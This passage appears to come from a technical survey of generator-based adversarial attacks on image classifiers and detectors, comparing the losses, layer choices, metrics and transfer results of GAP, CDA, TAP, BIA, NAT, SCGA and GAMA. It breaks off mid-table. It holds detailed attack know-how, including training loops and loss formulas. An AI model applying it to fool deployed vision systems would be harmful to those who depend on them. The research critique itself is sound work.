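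Suppose five photographs have bicycle scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and only those ranked first and third contain a bicycle. Precision is 1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so AP is 0.83. If an attack halves all five scores, their order and the AP stay the same, but every score is now below 0.5, so the model reports no bicycles. An attack can therefore stop a model from reporting any objects without changing mAP. This makes mAP more useful for an application that ranks images, such as photo search, than for one that acts on the reported labels.

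An object detector's prediction counts as correct only if its box also overlaps the true box enough. Aich and colleagues require 50% overlap in their detector tests.

The usual measure for single-label victim models is top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class matches the label. It can exaggerate an attack's damage when a picture contains several objects. If an ImageNet photograph is labelled "bicycle" and the attack makes the model name the rider's helmet instead, the answer counts as wrong even though the helmet is in the picture. Top-1 accuracy also penalises confusing two similar dog breeds as much as confusing a dog with a lorry.

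### Subtracting the clean score

Models make mistakes even without an attack, so a simple form of the fooling rate is the clean score minus the attacked score. In an older sense, the fooling rate is the share of images whose prediction changes, and Poursaeed and colleagues reported success rates of this kind for VGG-16. A third measure is the misclassification rate, which is one minus the attacked accuracy and so includes mistakes the model made before the attack.

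One GAMA result shows how far these measures can differ. A generator trained on VOC reduced the top-1 accuracy of an ImageNet VGG-16 from 70.2% to 3.1%. Accuracy fell by 67 points and the misclassification rate reached 97%, but that rate was already 30% before the attack. The attack may have changed anywhere from 67% to 100% of the predictions, because it can also turn one wrong answer into another.

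Comparing drops in score by subtraction can mislead when the clean scores differ. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, GAMA lowered the average overlap score of six classifiers from 82.7 to 32.7 on VOC, and from 66.6 to 18.5 on MS-COCO. These drops are nearly equal in points (50 and 48), but the attack removed 60% of the clean score on VOC and 72% on MS-COCO. Reporting both the clean and attacked scores lets readers calculate either figure.

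Both 2022 papers formally require only that the attack change the model's output, but the overlap score compares the output with the true labels. Suppose the model at first reports only "person" for the cyclist, and the perturbation makes it report "person, bicycle". The attack has formally succeeded, even though the overlap score has risen from 0.5 to 1.

### Common classes and simple pictures

"Person" is by far the most common label in both datasets, appearing in roughly two fifths of the VOC 2007 test images and about half of the MS-COCO validation images. A model under attack can therefore keep a reasonable score just by still recognizing people.

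Suppose a test set has 100 photographs, of which 30 show only a person, 30 show a person and one other object, and 40 show one object other than a person. If an attack makes the classifier answer "person" every time, the overlap score is 1 for the first 30 images, 0.5 for the next 30 and 0 for the rest, which averages to 45%. The attack looks half successful, even though the classifier's output no longer depends on the picture. Recall by class would show that the classifier had failed, because it would be 100% for "person" and 0% for everything else.

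The same problem affects a targeted test in the LPD-Attack paper. Aich and colleagues tried to make a DenseNet-169 classifier output "person" for every image, with a budget of 16 instead of their usual 10. Three attacks scored 34.6%, 34.9% and 35.0%, where a higher score is better for the attacker. The classifier would already have output "person" for many of the untouched photographs, but the paper doesn't give the score for untouched photographs against the same target. Without that baseline, it isn't clear that any of the three attacks achieved anything.

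The overlap score also depends on how many objects an image contains. If an attack removes exactly one true label and adds none, the score falls to 0 for an image with one object, 0.5 for two objects and 0.75 for four. A higher score on crowded images therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model resists attacks better on them.

An overall average may also be a poor measure of how well an attack works on scenes with several objects, because many of the pictures contain only one. The VOC images that Liu and colleagues attacked average 1.3 labels each, so at least 70% of them must have exactly one label if none is empty. The full test set, which also includes pictures the model mislabels, probably averages somewhat more labels per image. Neither 2022 paper splits its scores by class or by number of objects, even though both papers are about scenes with several objects.

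### How visible the change is

A score means little without its budget, because an attacker can fool almost any model by painting over the picture. But the budget doesn't measure what a person would notice. Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes closer. It compares small windows of the original picture x and the altered picture y:

SSIM = [(2μₓμ_y + C₁)(2σₓ_y + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μ_y² + C₁)(σₓ² + σ_y² + C₂)].

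Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓ_y is the covariance between the two versions. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the formula stable in dark or uniform areas, and are usually about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The picture's score is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the two versions are identical.

The following changes all use a budget of exactly 10:

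| Area of the picture | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| uniform sky, brightness 100 | every value rises by 10 | 0.995 |
| uniform sky, brightness 100 | values alternately rise and fall by 10 | 0.37 |
| grass, standard deviation 40 | values alternately rise and fall by 10 | 0.97 |

With the same perturbation budget of 10, a slight brightening of the sky is hard to see, but a fine chequered pattern on the sky is easy to see. The same pattern is almost completely hidden on grass.

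In *A Generative Adversarial Approach to Adversarial Attacks*, Soor, Pramanick and colleagues (2025) report that GAMA's perturbations spread across the image and are often visible. They attribute this to GAMA limiting the perturbation's size only through a term in its training objective. That explanation is wrong, because GAMA also clips every perturbation to its budget, but a perturbation within a budget of 10 can still be visible. The GAMA and LPD-Attack papers both call their perturbations imperceptible, and their evidence is the budget and some sample pictures, not a similarity score.

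Soor and colleagues designed a generator that concentrates the change in small, important regions and keeps structural similarity (SSIM) high. It caps perturbation values at 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, two and a half times GAMA's limit. Comparing the two attacks on this limit alone would favour GAMA, while comparing them on SSIM alone would favour the concentrated design. Because SSIM is averaged over the whole picture, a high score can also hide a conspicuous patch. If 90% of a picture is untouched and the rest has an SSIM of 0.37, the picture still scores 0.94.

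### What a report should state

Chance affects the scores too. Aich and colleagues trained GAMA five times with different random starting values, and the overlap score of one victim, a ResNet-152, ranged from 45.5 to 50.9. A published result is much easier to judge if it states:

- the goal of the attack, and whether the score compares the output with the true labels or with the clean output
- the formula, the threshold for reporting a class and the treatment of empty label sets
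- the clean and attacked scores for every victim, and for a targeted attack the score of unaltered images against the same target
- the average number of missed and false labels per image
- separate results by class and by number of objects
- the budget on the 0 to 255 scale, the image size at which it applies and a measure of similarity
- how the tester selected the images, and how much the score varies when the generator is trained again

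## How generators are trained on single-object images

LPD-Attack and GAMA use the same basic training procedure as four earlier methods (GAP, CDA, TAP and BIA). All four train a generator against a fixed surrogate, usually an ImageNet classifier. They differ mainly in the loss, the number that training is meant to lower or raise.

### The training loop

The training software repeats these steps, usually with 16 images at a time:

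1. The generator turns a clean image x into a new image G(x), with no limit on the changes.
2. The software clips G(x) to the budget, which gives the perturbed image x′.
3. The surrogate, whose weights stay frozen, processes x and x′.
4. The software computes the loss from the surrogate's scores or mid-layer features.
5. The software works out how the loss depends on each of the generator's weights and adjusts those weights slightly.

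The clipping in step 2 follows the formula

x′ = min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε)),

and the software then limits the result to valid colour values. Suppose a pixel is (200, 120, 4), the budget is 10 and the generator proposes (230, 118, 60). Clipping gives (210, 118, 14).

GAP's generator instead outputs the perturbation itself, and GAP scales the whole perturbation down until its largest value fits the budget. The proposal above, a change of (+30, −2, +56), shrinks to about (+5.4, −0.4, +10). A single extreme value therefore makes all the others smaller, whereas clipping lets many values reach the limit at once. As a result, two attacks with the same budget can change a picture by quite different total amounts.

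Clipping can stop a colour value from contributing to a training update. If the generator's output for that value is already beyond the limit, a slightly different output gives the same clipped image.

Some papers call the surrogate a "discriminator". The word comes from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, but here only the generator is trained. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a true discriminator loss to GAP and got worse results.

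The generators in CDA, TAP and BIA share a design first used in work on image style transfer. Some layers shrink the picture, a chain of residual blocks processes the smaller version, and further layers enlarge it again. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), who introduced BIA in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, examined the output of each part and found that the shrinking layers mainly extracted features, while the residual blocks added most of the noise. Training usually takes one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, or about 80,000 updates.

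At test time the attacker needs only the generator and the clipping step, not the image's label.

### Losses on the final scores

GAP uses the surrogate's probability p for the true class. The cross-entropy is H = −log p, which is near 0 when the surrogate is confident and right, and grows as p falls. The generator learns to minimise

L = −log H.

The outer logarithm changes which images influence training most. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the raw score of the true class.

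| Probability of the true class | Plain cross-entropy | GAP's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

With plain cross-entropy, images that the surrogate already misclassifies have a large influence on training, and those it still classifies confidently have almost none. GAP's loss reverses this, so training concentrates on the images that the generator has not yet disrupted.

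At a budget of 10, GAP's highest fooling rate (the share of changed predictions) for image-dependent perturbations was 98.3%, with Inception-v3 as both surrogate and victim. Poursaeed and colleagues tested transfer only with universal perturbations, limiting the total change instead of the largest change. A universal perturbation trained on ResNet-152 fooled that model 79.5% of the time but VGG-16 only 31.9%.

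Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced CDA, which compares the surrogate's scores before and after the perturbation. If a is the list of clean scores and a′ the list of perturbed scores, the generator learns to maximise

R = −log [ exp(a′ᵧ − aᵧ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) ],

where y is the true class and k runs over all classes. This is the ordinary cross-entropy formula with the change in each score in place of the score itself. The attacker doesn't need true labels, because the surrogate's prediction on the clean image can serve as y.

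A single-label surrogate might give a clean image scores of 3 for person, 2 for bicycle and −2 for dog. If the perturbation has lowered the person score to −1, plain cross-entropy pushes the bicycle score up with a strength of 0.94 and the dog score with a strength of 0.02, because the bicycle score is already the highest. CDA's loss uses each score's change from its clean value, so it pushes both up with a strength of 0.50, since neither has changed. Naseer and colleagues believe that a training signal based on these changes depends less on the particular training images.

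To test this, they trained generators on paintings with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Generators trained with plain cross-entropy fooled VGG-16 on 79.2% of images, and those trained with CDA's loss fooled it on 87.0%. These results don't compare CDA with GAP. Part of CDA's advantage over plain cross-entropy is that its loss still has a strong effect when the surrogate is confident, and GAP's loss already does too because of its outer logarithm.

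In CDA's main transfer result, a generator trained on ImageNet against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 95.4% of images at a perturbation budget of 10. A generator trained against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on only 52.6%.

Naseer and colleagues also measured the effect of random noise, which few papers do. At the same budget, Gaussian noise changed the predictions of three ImageNet classifiers on 17% to 24% of images. A generator with a fooling rate of 20% may therefore have learned nothing useful.

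### Losses on mid-layer features

TAP leaves the final scores out of the loss. Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, choose one layer ℓ in the middle of the surrogate and train the generator to maximise

‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the layer's features for the clean and perturbed images. The training needs no labels at all. They expected a large disturbance in the middle of the network to carry through to the later layers and cause a wrong prediction.

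They compared the three losses on 5,000 ImageNet validation images at a budget of 10. The table gives fooling rates in percent.

| Surrogate → victim | GAP | CDA | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 → VGG-16 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-152 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 68.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception-v3 | 56.1 | 57.7 | 86.0 |
| Average of all 20 pairs | 73.5 | 76.5 | 86.8 |

CDA beat GAP by only three points on average, and it didn't lead in every setting. When the surrogate was a chest X-ray diagnosis network and the victims were ImageNet classifiers, GAP averaged 59.0%, CDA 50.0% and TAP 68.5%.

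BIA also attacks a middle layer, but the generator minimises the cosine similarity between the two sets of features,

cos(f_ℓ(x), f_ℓ(x′)) = f_ℓ(x) · f_ℓ(x′) / (‖f_ℓ(x)‖ ‖f_ℓ(x′)‖).

Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the features. Suppose a layer has two features, with values (3, 4) for the clean image. A perturbation that doubles them to (6, 8) scores 25 on TAP's loss, but the cosine similarity stays at 1, so it makes no difference to BIA's loss. A perturbation that changes them to (5, 0) scores only 20 on TAP's loss but lowers the cosine similarity to 0.6. The doubling is therefore the stronger perturbation under TAP's loss, and the change in direction is stronger under BIA's.

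Zhang and colleagues wanted a generator trained only on ImageNet to work on classifiers for other kinds of picture, and they added two optional modules for this. The normalisation module randomly changes the brightness and contrast of both images before the surrogate processes them:

RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ.

μ and σ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation. The software draws μ′ at random around 0.50 and σ′ around 0.75, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since σ is about 0.23, the contrast falls to roughly 30% of normal. The generator therefore has to disrupt the features under conditions unlike those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Common alternatives such as random cropping, flipping and colour changes helped less and sometimes weakened the attack.

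A layer's output consists of separate maps called channels. Each channel responds to a particular pattern, and some respond mostly to background. The attention module averages the channels at each position in the picture and multiplies the features by that average, so positions where many channels respond, usually on the object, count for more in the loss.

BIA's clearest result came from a generator trained against an ImageNet DenseNet-169 and tested, with a perturbation budget of 10, on nine classifiers for bird species, car models and aircraft types. It cut their average top-1 accuracy from 90.9% to 29.2%, while CDA cut it to 61.9%. Adding the normalisation module lowered accuracy to 27.7%, and adding the attention module instead lowered it to 20.8%. The modules don't always work well together, and combining them was less effective with this surrogate. Zhang and colleagues did not compare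 BIA with TAP, so these figures don't show which feature loss is better.

### Why feature losses transferred better

A classifier's last layers combine features into scores for its own list of classes. A loss on those scores can teach the generator to exploit the surrogate's boundaries between classes, which may be different in another model. Nakka and Salzmann's results fit this explanation. All three losses produced fooling rates above 96% when the surrogate and victim were the same model, and TAP had a large advantage only when they were different.

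The layers nearest the input are more alike across networks, since they mostly detect edges and colours, but Nakka and Salzmann found that disrupting them took larger perturbations. Middle layers respond to textures, and these texture features are similar in many networks and easy enough to disrupt within a small perturbation budget.

Nakka and Salzmann's similarity measurements support only part of this account. In the paper's supplement, they compare layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers represent the same images and has a maximum of 1. Middle layers of VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 scored up to 0.79, while the last layers compared scored 0.45. For ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, however, the chosen middle layers scored 0.76 and the last ones 0.74, so similarity alone would give little reason to prefer the middle layers for that pair.

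BIA's results suggest that the advantage of mid-layer losses depends on the victim. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate and seven ImageNet classifiers as victims, including the surrogate itself, plain BIA (without its modules) reduced average accuracy to 12.1% and CDA to 12.4%. The gap of more than 30 points appeared on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, whose classes overlap little with ImageNet's. On four datasets of small or simple pictures, such as CIFAR-10, CDA was slightly better than plain BIA with the same surrogate. Mid-layer losses are therefore a good default, but they weren't better in every one of the original experiments.

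### Finding the right layer

The layer for a feature loss can't be chosen from theory, so Nakka and Salzmann train one generator for each block of layers and keep the one that transfers best. The networks they studied have about five blocks, so a full search takes about five training runs for each surrogate and dataset. The search also needs at least one other model to measure transfer on.

In practice the search can take much less computation. Nakka and Salzmann ran theirs with only 10,000 training images from each dataset, and for each surrogate the same layer worked best in almost every case, whatever the training images or the victim. For VGG-16 it was the first layer of the fourth convolutional block, and for ResNet-152 it was the third of four stages. An attacker with one of these ImageNet surrogates can reuse the published layer. The best layer may differ for a surrogate trained on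 VOC or MS-COCO scenes, so someone who attacks scenes should probably repeat at least a small search.

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues found that a late layer transferred best to other ImageNet classifiers. A middle layer worked best against the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, and an early layer worked best against the classifiers of simple pictures. Nakka and Salzmann found that middle layers worked best against other ImageNet classifiers. The results differ, possibly because the two teams used different losses, so a layer that works well for TAP isn't necessarily the best one for BIA.

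### Comparison with per-image attacks

A per-image attack runs a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate at every step, for each image. Wang and colleagues used ten steps in their benchmark, or 300 when the attack had to produce a chosen label. Zhang and colleagues used 100 steps for the per-image attacks in their comparison.

A rough count shows when a generator pays off. Training on ImageNet takes at least 1.2 million forward and backward passes through the surrogate. A per-image attack needs the same number for

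- 120,000 pictures at 10 steps each
- 12,000 pictures at 100 steps each
- 4,000 pictures at 300 steps each.

The true break-even points are higher, because the count leaves out the generator's own computation and any search for a layer. But a smaller training set may be enough. In one of Nakka and Salzmann's tests, GAP, CDA and TAP all gained little from training on more than about 5,000 ImageNet images.

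How strong a generator looks also depends on the attack it is compared with. Nakka and Salzmann used TAP's feature loss in a ten-step per-image attack, which fooled other models on 41.8% of images on average, against 86.8% for the generator. Since both used the same loss, the gap seems to support the claim that a generator learns more transferable weaknesses by training on many images, although the per-image attack included none of the usual techniques for improving transfer.

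Zhang and colleagues compared BIA with DIM, a per-image attack that randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step and averages over past steps. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, DIM lowered the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers to 18.6%, compared with 24.9% for plain BIA and 17.9% for BIA with its normalisation module. On the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, however, plain BIA lowered average accuracy to 51.1%, while DIM lowered it only to 71.5%. Generators thus had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar kinds of picture, at least over the per-image attacks of that time.

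### Newer designs

TAP's loss covers every channel in a layer, but a generator can raise it by disrupting only a few. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) examined a TAP generator trained against VGG-16 and found that 424 of the layer's 512 channels hardly changed. The most disrupted channels all responded to similar circular textures, and the generator added much the same circular pattern to every picture. Such an attack works only if the victim model is also sensitive to that pattern.

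NAT trains a separate generator for each channel, which its authors call a neuron. The loss is TAP's squared distance, computed on channel j alone:

‖f_ℓʲ(x) − f_ℓʲ(x′)‖².

Training all 512 generators in full would take a long time, so Nakka and Alahi first train each one on about 3% of ImageNet, which takes 15 minutes. They rank the generators by how well they fool another model, DenseNet-121, and then train the best 40 on the whole dataset. If training time grows in proportion to the data, a full run takes about 8 hours. The short runs would take 128 hours and the full runs 320, which together is nearly 19 days on one machine. An attacker who wanted only the single best generator would need under six days.

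At a budget of 10, the top-ranked generator fooled 16 convolutional networks on 84.0% of images on average, compared with 71.5% for TAP and 64.8% for BIA. On seven vision transformers, the rate was 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for BIA. Both transformer rates are close to what Naseer and colleagues measured for random noise on convolutional networks, so it is unclear how much either attack achieves on transformers without testing random noise on them too.

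Nakka and Alahi also let the attacker try several generators on the same picture and counted a success if any of them worked. With ten tries, the success rates rose to 93.9% and 44.9%. This approach requires the attacker to see the victim model's outputs, which makes it a query attack as well as a transfer attack, so the single-try results are the fair ones to compare with TAP and BIA.

Anyone reimplementing the older attacks is better off taking the formulas from the original papers than from NAT's overview table. The table gives GAP's loss as a function of the clean image, which the generator can't affect, and it reverses the subtraction in CDA's loss, so training would make the true class more likely.

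Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, keep BIA's loss on the surrogate but change what happens inside the generator. They found that object outlines are still clear in the generator's early residual blocks but blur in later ones. Their method, SCGA, tries to preserve the outlines so that the perturbation falls on the objects rather than the background.

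SCGA keeps a second copy of the generator, called the teacher, whose weights θ′ are a running average of the trained generator's weights θ:

θ′ ← ηθ′ + (1 − η)θ, with η between 0 and 1.

Averaging smooths out erratic changes between updates. An extra term in the loss penalises the trained generator when the features in its early blocks differ too much from the teacher's. The attacker uses the teacher at test time, still in a single pass, so only training requires extra computation.

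Jeong and colleagues measured how much the overlap between the generator's features and the objects varied from block to block. Adding SCGA reduced the variation for five of the six attacks they modified, including CDA, BIA and GAMA, but increased it for TAP, from 2.59 to 2.98, so the proposed mechanism may not apply to every loss. They also introduced the accidental correction rate, the share of originally wrong predictions that an attack makes right. The ordinary fooling rate counts these corrections as successes.

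All of these methods need a pre-trained surrogate, but PGA, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, does not.

### Use on scenes with several objects

Most of these generators learned from pictures with one labelled object, but some of the original papers also tested them on scenes.

| Method | Training images | Tests on scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | ImageNet, Cityscapes | segmentation |
| CDA | ImageNet, paintings, comics, chest X-rays | none |
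| TAP | ImageNet, paintings, comics, chest X-rays | object detection |
| BIA | ImageNet, bird photographs | none |
| NAT | ImageNet | none |
| SCGA | ImageNet | segmentation and object detection |

GAP's segmentation test used the same model as surrogate and victim, so it doesn't measure transfer. TAP's test is more informative because Nakka and Salzmann trained generators against ImageNet classifiers and used them on four object detectors for Pascal VOC, with a budget of 16. The detectors' mean average precision was 62.7 on clean images. A TAP generator trained with DenseNet-121 reduced it to 5.0, while GAP and CDA reduced it to about 14. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, CDA was slightly stronger than TAP. The scoring ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.5, so an attack could lower the score just by making the detectors less confident.

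Generators trained on single-object images can thus seriously degrade a model's performance on scenes with several objects. None of the six papers trained a generator against a multi-label classifier. TAP and BIA can be trained this way without changing their losses, because neither uses labels. GAP and CDA assume one correct class per image, so an attacker has to adapt their losses first.

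## Why single-object designs weaken when trained on scenes

Research on attacks for multi-object scenes starts from the claim that generators designed for single-object pictures do badly on such scenes. Aich and colleagues write in the GAMA paper that these methods "perform poorly" when trained on scenes because their training ignores what the objects are. *Generative attack in complex real-world scenarios* (2026) makes the weaker claim that these attacks "might fail" to handle relationships between objects.

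Single-object designs may weaken when trained on scenes because multi-label classifiers have a separate threshold for each label, so an attack has more to change. The two Riverside papers suggest three other possible explanations. Damage to one part of the picture may satisfy the older losses, the layer they attack may not suit a surrogate trained on scenes, and attacking objects one by one may require a mask for each.

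### Scores after training on scenes

For the comparison with GAMA, Aich and colleagues retrained GAP, CDA, TAP and BIA on VOC or MS-COCO against multi-label surrogates. They adapted GAP and CDA by replacing cross-entropy loss with binary cross-entropy, which sums a separate error for each class.

The table gives the average top-1 accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers after each attack, at a budget of 10. Their clean accuracy is 73.8%, and lower scores are better for the attacker.

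| Training set | Surrogate | GAP | CDA | TAP | BIA | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | VGG-19 | 51.0 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 35.8 | 19.6 |
| VOC | ResNet-152 | 50.1 | 42.2 | 43.6 | 36.4 | 22.4 |
| VOC | DenseNet-169 | 56.6 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 26.1 |
| MS-COCO | VGG-19 | 39.6 | 36.4 | 17.1 | 24.4 | 19.8 |
| MS-COCO | ResNet-152 | 32.7 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| MS-COCO | DenseNet-169 | 38.6 | 47.3 | 29.5 | 32.0 | 12.0 |

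When trained on VOC with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the four older attacks reduced the victims' accuracy to between 36% and 50%. Aich and colleagues contrast this with the accuracy "close to 0%" that TAP and BIA reach when trained on ImageNet. This contrast exaggerates how much the attacks weaken. In Zhang and colleagues' original BIA experiments, an ImageNet-trained generator reduced the same six classifiers' average accuracy to 7.6% with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, but only to 22.1% with VGG-16. TAP brought accuracy close to zero for only some pairs of surrogate and victim.

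### A separate threshold for each label

In the earlier cyclist example, the raw scores are 3 for person, 2 for bicycle and −2 for dog. Lowering the person score by 0.6 and raising the bicycle score by 0.6 changes a softmax classifier's answer from person to bicycle. A multi-label classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reports every class whose raw score is above 0, so to remove both true labels, an attack must lower the person score by more than 3 and the bicycle score by more than 2.

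A generator trained with ordinary cross-entropy could therefore learn changes that are useless against a multi-label model. The retrained baselines avoid this particular problem, because binary cross-entropy covers every class:

H = −Σ [ yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ) ],

where yₖ is 1 if class k is present and 0 if not, and pₖ is the model's probability for it. But the error for a single label has no upper limit, so one badly wrong label can outweigh several that are slightly wrong.

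| Scores for person, bicycle, dog | Labels reported | H |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −2 (clean) | person, bicycle | 0.30 |
| −1, −1, −2 | none | 2.75 |
| −6, 2, −2 | bicycle | 6.26 |

The generator receives more than twice as much reward for hiding only the person with high confidence as for hiding both objects. GAP's outer logarithm doesn't correct this, because it scales the gradient for every label in an image by the same factor.

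The problem with CDA is that its training initially pushes more toward adding false labels than removing true ones. Its formula uses the change in each score, so before training has changed any scores, binary cross-entropy pushes equally hard on every label. In a picture with two kinds of object, 18 of the 20 VOC labels, or 78 of the 80 MS-COCO labels, are for absent classes. This imbalance might help explain why CDA, unlike the other three older attacks, did worse with MS-COCO than with VOC when the surrogate was ResNet-152.

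GAP's results are also consistent with the loss being part of the problem. After GAP was trained on VOC against ResNet-152, its attack left that model with an overlap score above 72, compared with 83 on clean images. CDA lowered the score to 47 and GAMA to 20. GAP barely fooled the surrogate it was trained against, so poor transfer alone can't explain its weakness.

Thresholds can't explain the results for TAP and BIA, whose losses use neither labels nor final scores. Multi-label victims also don't seem especially hard to fool. The next table shows the share of the clean score that each attack removed for two groups of victims that the VOC-trained generators had not seen, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

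| Attack | MS-COCO multi-label classifiers | ImageNet single-label classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 32% | 32% |
| CDA | 40% | 43% |
| TAP | 41% | 41% |
| BIA | 47% | 51% |

The two shares differ by at most about six points with the other two surrogates. The overlap score and top-1 accuracy are different measures, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, if separate thresholds did much to protect multi-label models, the first column should be clearly lower.

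### Damage to one region

In the LPD-Attack paper, Aich and colleagues argue that older attacks compare clean and perturbed features only "globally", over the whole picture. An attack can do much better on a global comparison by changing only one object.

Suppose a layer produces two features at each of two positions, with one position on the person and the other on the bicycle. In the clean picture, the features at both positions are (1, 0). The table shows two possible perturbations. TAP's training raises the squared distance between the clean and perturbed features, and BIA's lowers their cosine similarity.

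| Person | Bicycle | Squared distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 7) | (1, 0) | 50 | 0.10 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 20 | 0 |

The first perturbation leaves the bicycle untouched. TAP's loss nevertheless favours it, and it brings BIA's loss most of the way to its minimum.

A generator can still attack both objects, because the budget limits each pixel value separately and a large change to the person doesn't reduce how much the bicycle can change. In the first row, also changing the bicycle to (0, 3) would raise TAP's distance from 50 to 60. TAP therefore always gains from attacking the second object too. BIA gains little, since its similarity can only fall from 0.10 to 0, so training might neglect the bicycle. If this were the main problem, BIA should weaken more than TAP. The table of ImageNet scores doesn't consistently show this, since BIA beat TAP with all three surrogates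 on VOC but lost to it with all three on MS-COCO.

Nakka and Salzmann also saw TAP's textures repeat over the whole picture, which suggests that the damage is not limited to a single object. However, their pictures came from ImageNet, and a generator might behave differently on scenes.

A direct test would be to count how many of each photograph's true labels the classifier still predicts after the attack, or to measure the feature change separately inside each object's bounding box, which MS-COCO and VOC both provide. Neither Riverside paper reports such a measurement for the older attacks, so this explanation is plausible for BIA but untested.

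### A layer chosen for other data

TAP and BIA attack a layer that their designers chose using ImageNet models. Both Riverside papers attribute the weak results after training on scenes to that choice. The GAMA paper offers this as a hypothesis, while the LPD-Attack paper treats the weak results themselves as proof that the layer is sensitive to the training data. But neither paper gives scores for TAP or BIA at other layers, so the results don't show that another layer would have done better.

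The best evidence against the idea is the layer search by Nakka and Salzmann, in which the training pictures made almost no difference to which layer worked best. The supplement to the TAP paper lists one exception, in which a deeper layer worked best when the attack was trained on ImageNet pictures with a VGG-16 surrogate and tested on object detectors. However, the search used only ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, whereas the Riverside team changed both the surrogate and the pictures.

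Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the surrogate may matter. Nakka and Salzmann attacked dense block 8 of an ImageNet DenseNet-121 but dense block 12 of their chest X-ray network, and they don't explain the change.

The choice of layer can't explain why GAP and CDA weaken, because neither attacks a middle layer. For TAP and BIA, experiments on VOC could quickly settle whether the layer is responsible. Each run takes about an hour, so trying five layers would take an afternoon for each surrogate.

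### Masks for every object

The LPD-Attack paper also claims that using single-object attacks on scenes would require a binary mask for every object, marking which pixels belong to it, so that the attacker could perturb each object independently. These masks are expensive to make, and an attacker can't expect to have them for a victim's pictures.

The older generators can be trained on scenes with several objects. Each one takes in the whole picture and can change any pixel, and its loss uses scores or features computed from the whole picture. Aich and colleagues trained GAP, CDA and TAP on VOC and MS-COCO, and the only change they list to the losses is a switch to binary cross-entropy. The attacks still lowered the scores of multi-label classifiers.

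A mask might help an attacker confine the perturbation to the bicycle, for example to keep it off the person's face. But a mask isn't necessary even for hiding one label and keeping the rest, because per-image attacks can do that by specifying the labels. The lack of a mask therefore doesn't explain why single-object designs weaken when trained on scenes.

### What else differs between the training sets

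There is a gap between ImageNet-trained and scene-trained generators, but the number of objects is only one of several differences in their training. The ImageNet column describes the training used by Zhang and colleagues and by Nakka and Salzmann, and the other two columns describe the GAMA experiments.

| | ImageNet | MS-COCO | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 1.2 million | about 118,000 | about 16,500 |
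| Classes the surrogate knows | 1,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Labels per picture | 1 | often several | often only 1 or 2 |
| Updates to the generator | about 80,000 | about 37,000 | about 10,000 |
| Same data as the ImageNet victims | yes | no | no |

The number of updates for each scene dataset is calculated from the batch size of 16 and the number of passes through the data, ten for VOC and five for MS-COCO. A VOC generator received about an eighth as many updates as an ImageNet one.

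Comparing generators trained on MS-COCO and VOC does not support the idea that having several objects in a picture makes training harder. MS-COCO pictures contain more labelled classes on average than VOC pictures, yet GAP, TAP and BIA were all stronger when trained on MS-COCO, for every surrogate. MS-COCO is also larger and covers more classes, which may have outweighed any harm from the additional objects.

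Transfer can also be weak when the training images don't contain several objects. Zhang and colleagues trained generators against a bird-species classifier on 5,794 bird photographs, which normally have one main subject. The attacks reduced the average accuracy of ImageNet classifiers to 44.2% with BIA and 51.0% with CDA. Generators trained on VOC scenes with ResNet-152 were more effective, reducing it to 36.4% with BIA and 42.2% with CDA. This ranking is rough because the surrogates differ and the bird experiment includes one more victim model.

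Researchers disagree about how much the number of training pictures matters. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the bird experiment that a generator needs a large dataset such as ImageNet. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) likewise credits large-scale ImageNet training for the strong transfer of an earlier attack. But *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) describes a generator trained on 50,000 random ImageNet pictures and reports that the choice of pictures made little difference, since even paintings worked.

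Nakka and Salzmann's results support the second view, since VOC has more than three times the roughly 5,000 pictures at which their attacks levelled off. In another test, with the chest X-ray network as the surrogate, TAP changed 70.3% of predictions after training on 40,000 comics and 69.0% after training on 10,000. With paintings, it changed 70.7% after 80,000 pictures and 71.9% after 10,000. The bird photographs were few and showed only birds, so their lack of variety may have done more harm than their small number.

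**What the surrogate has learned** is a better-supported explanation, because one experiment comes close to isolating it. Nakka and Salzmann trained generators on the same 40,000 comics against two surrogates, a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet and the chest X-ray network. The table gives the average fooling rate on four other ImageNet classifiers.

| Attack | ImageNet surrogate | X-ray surrogate |
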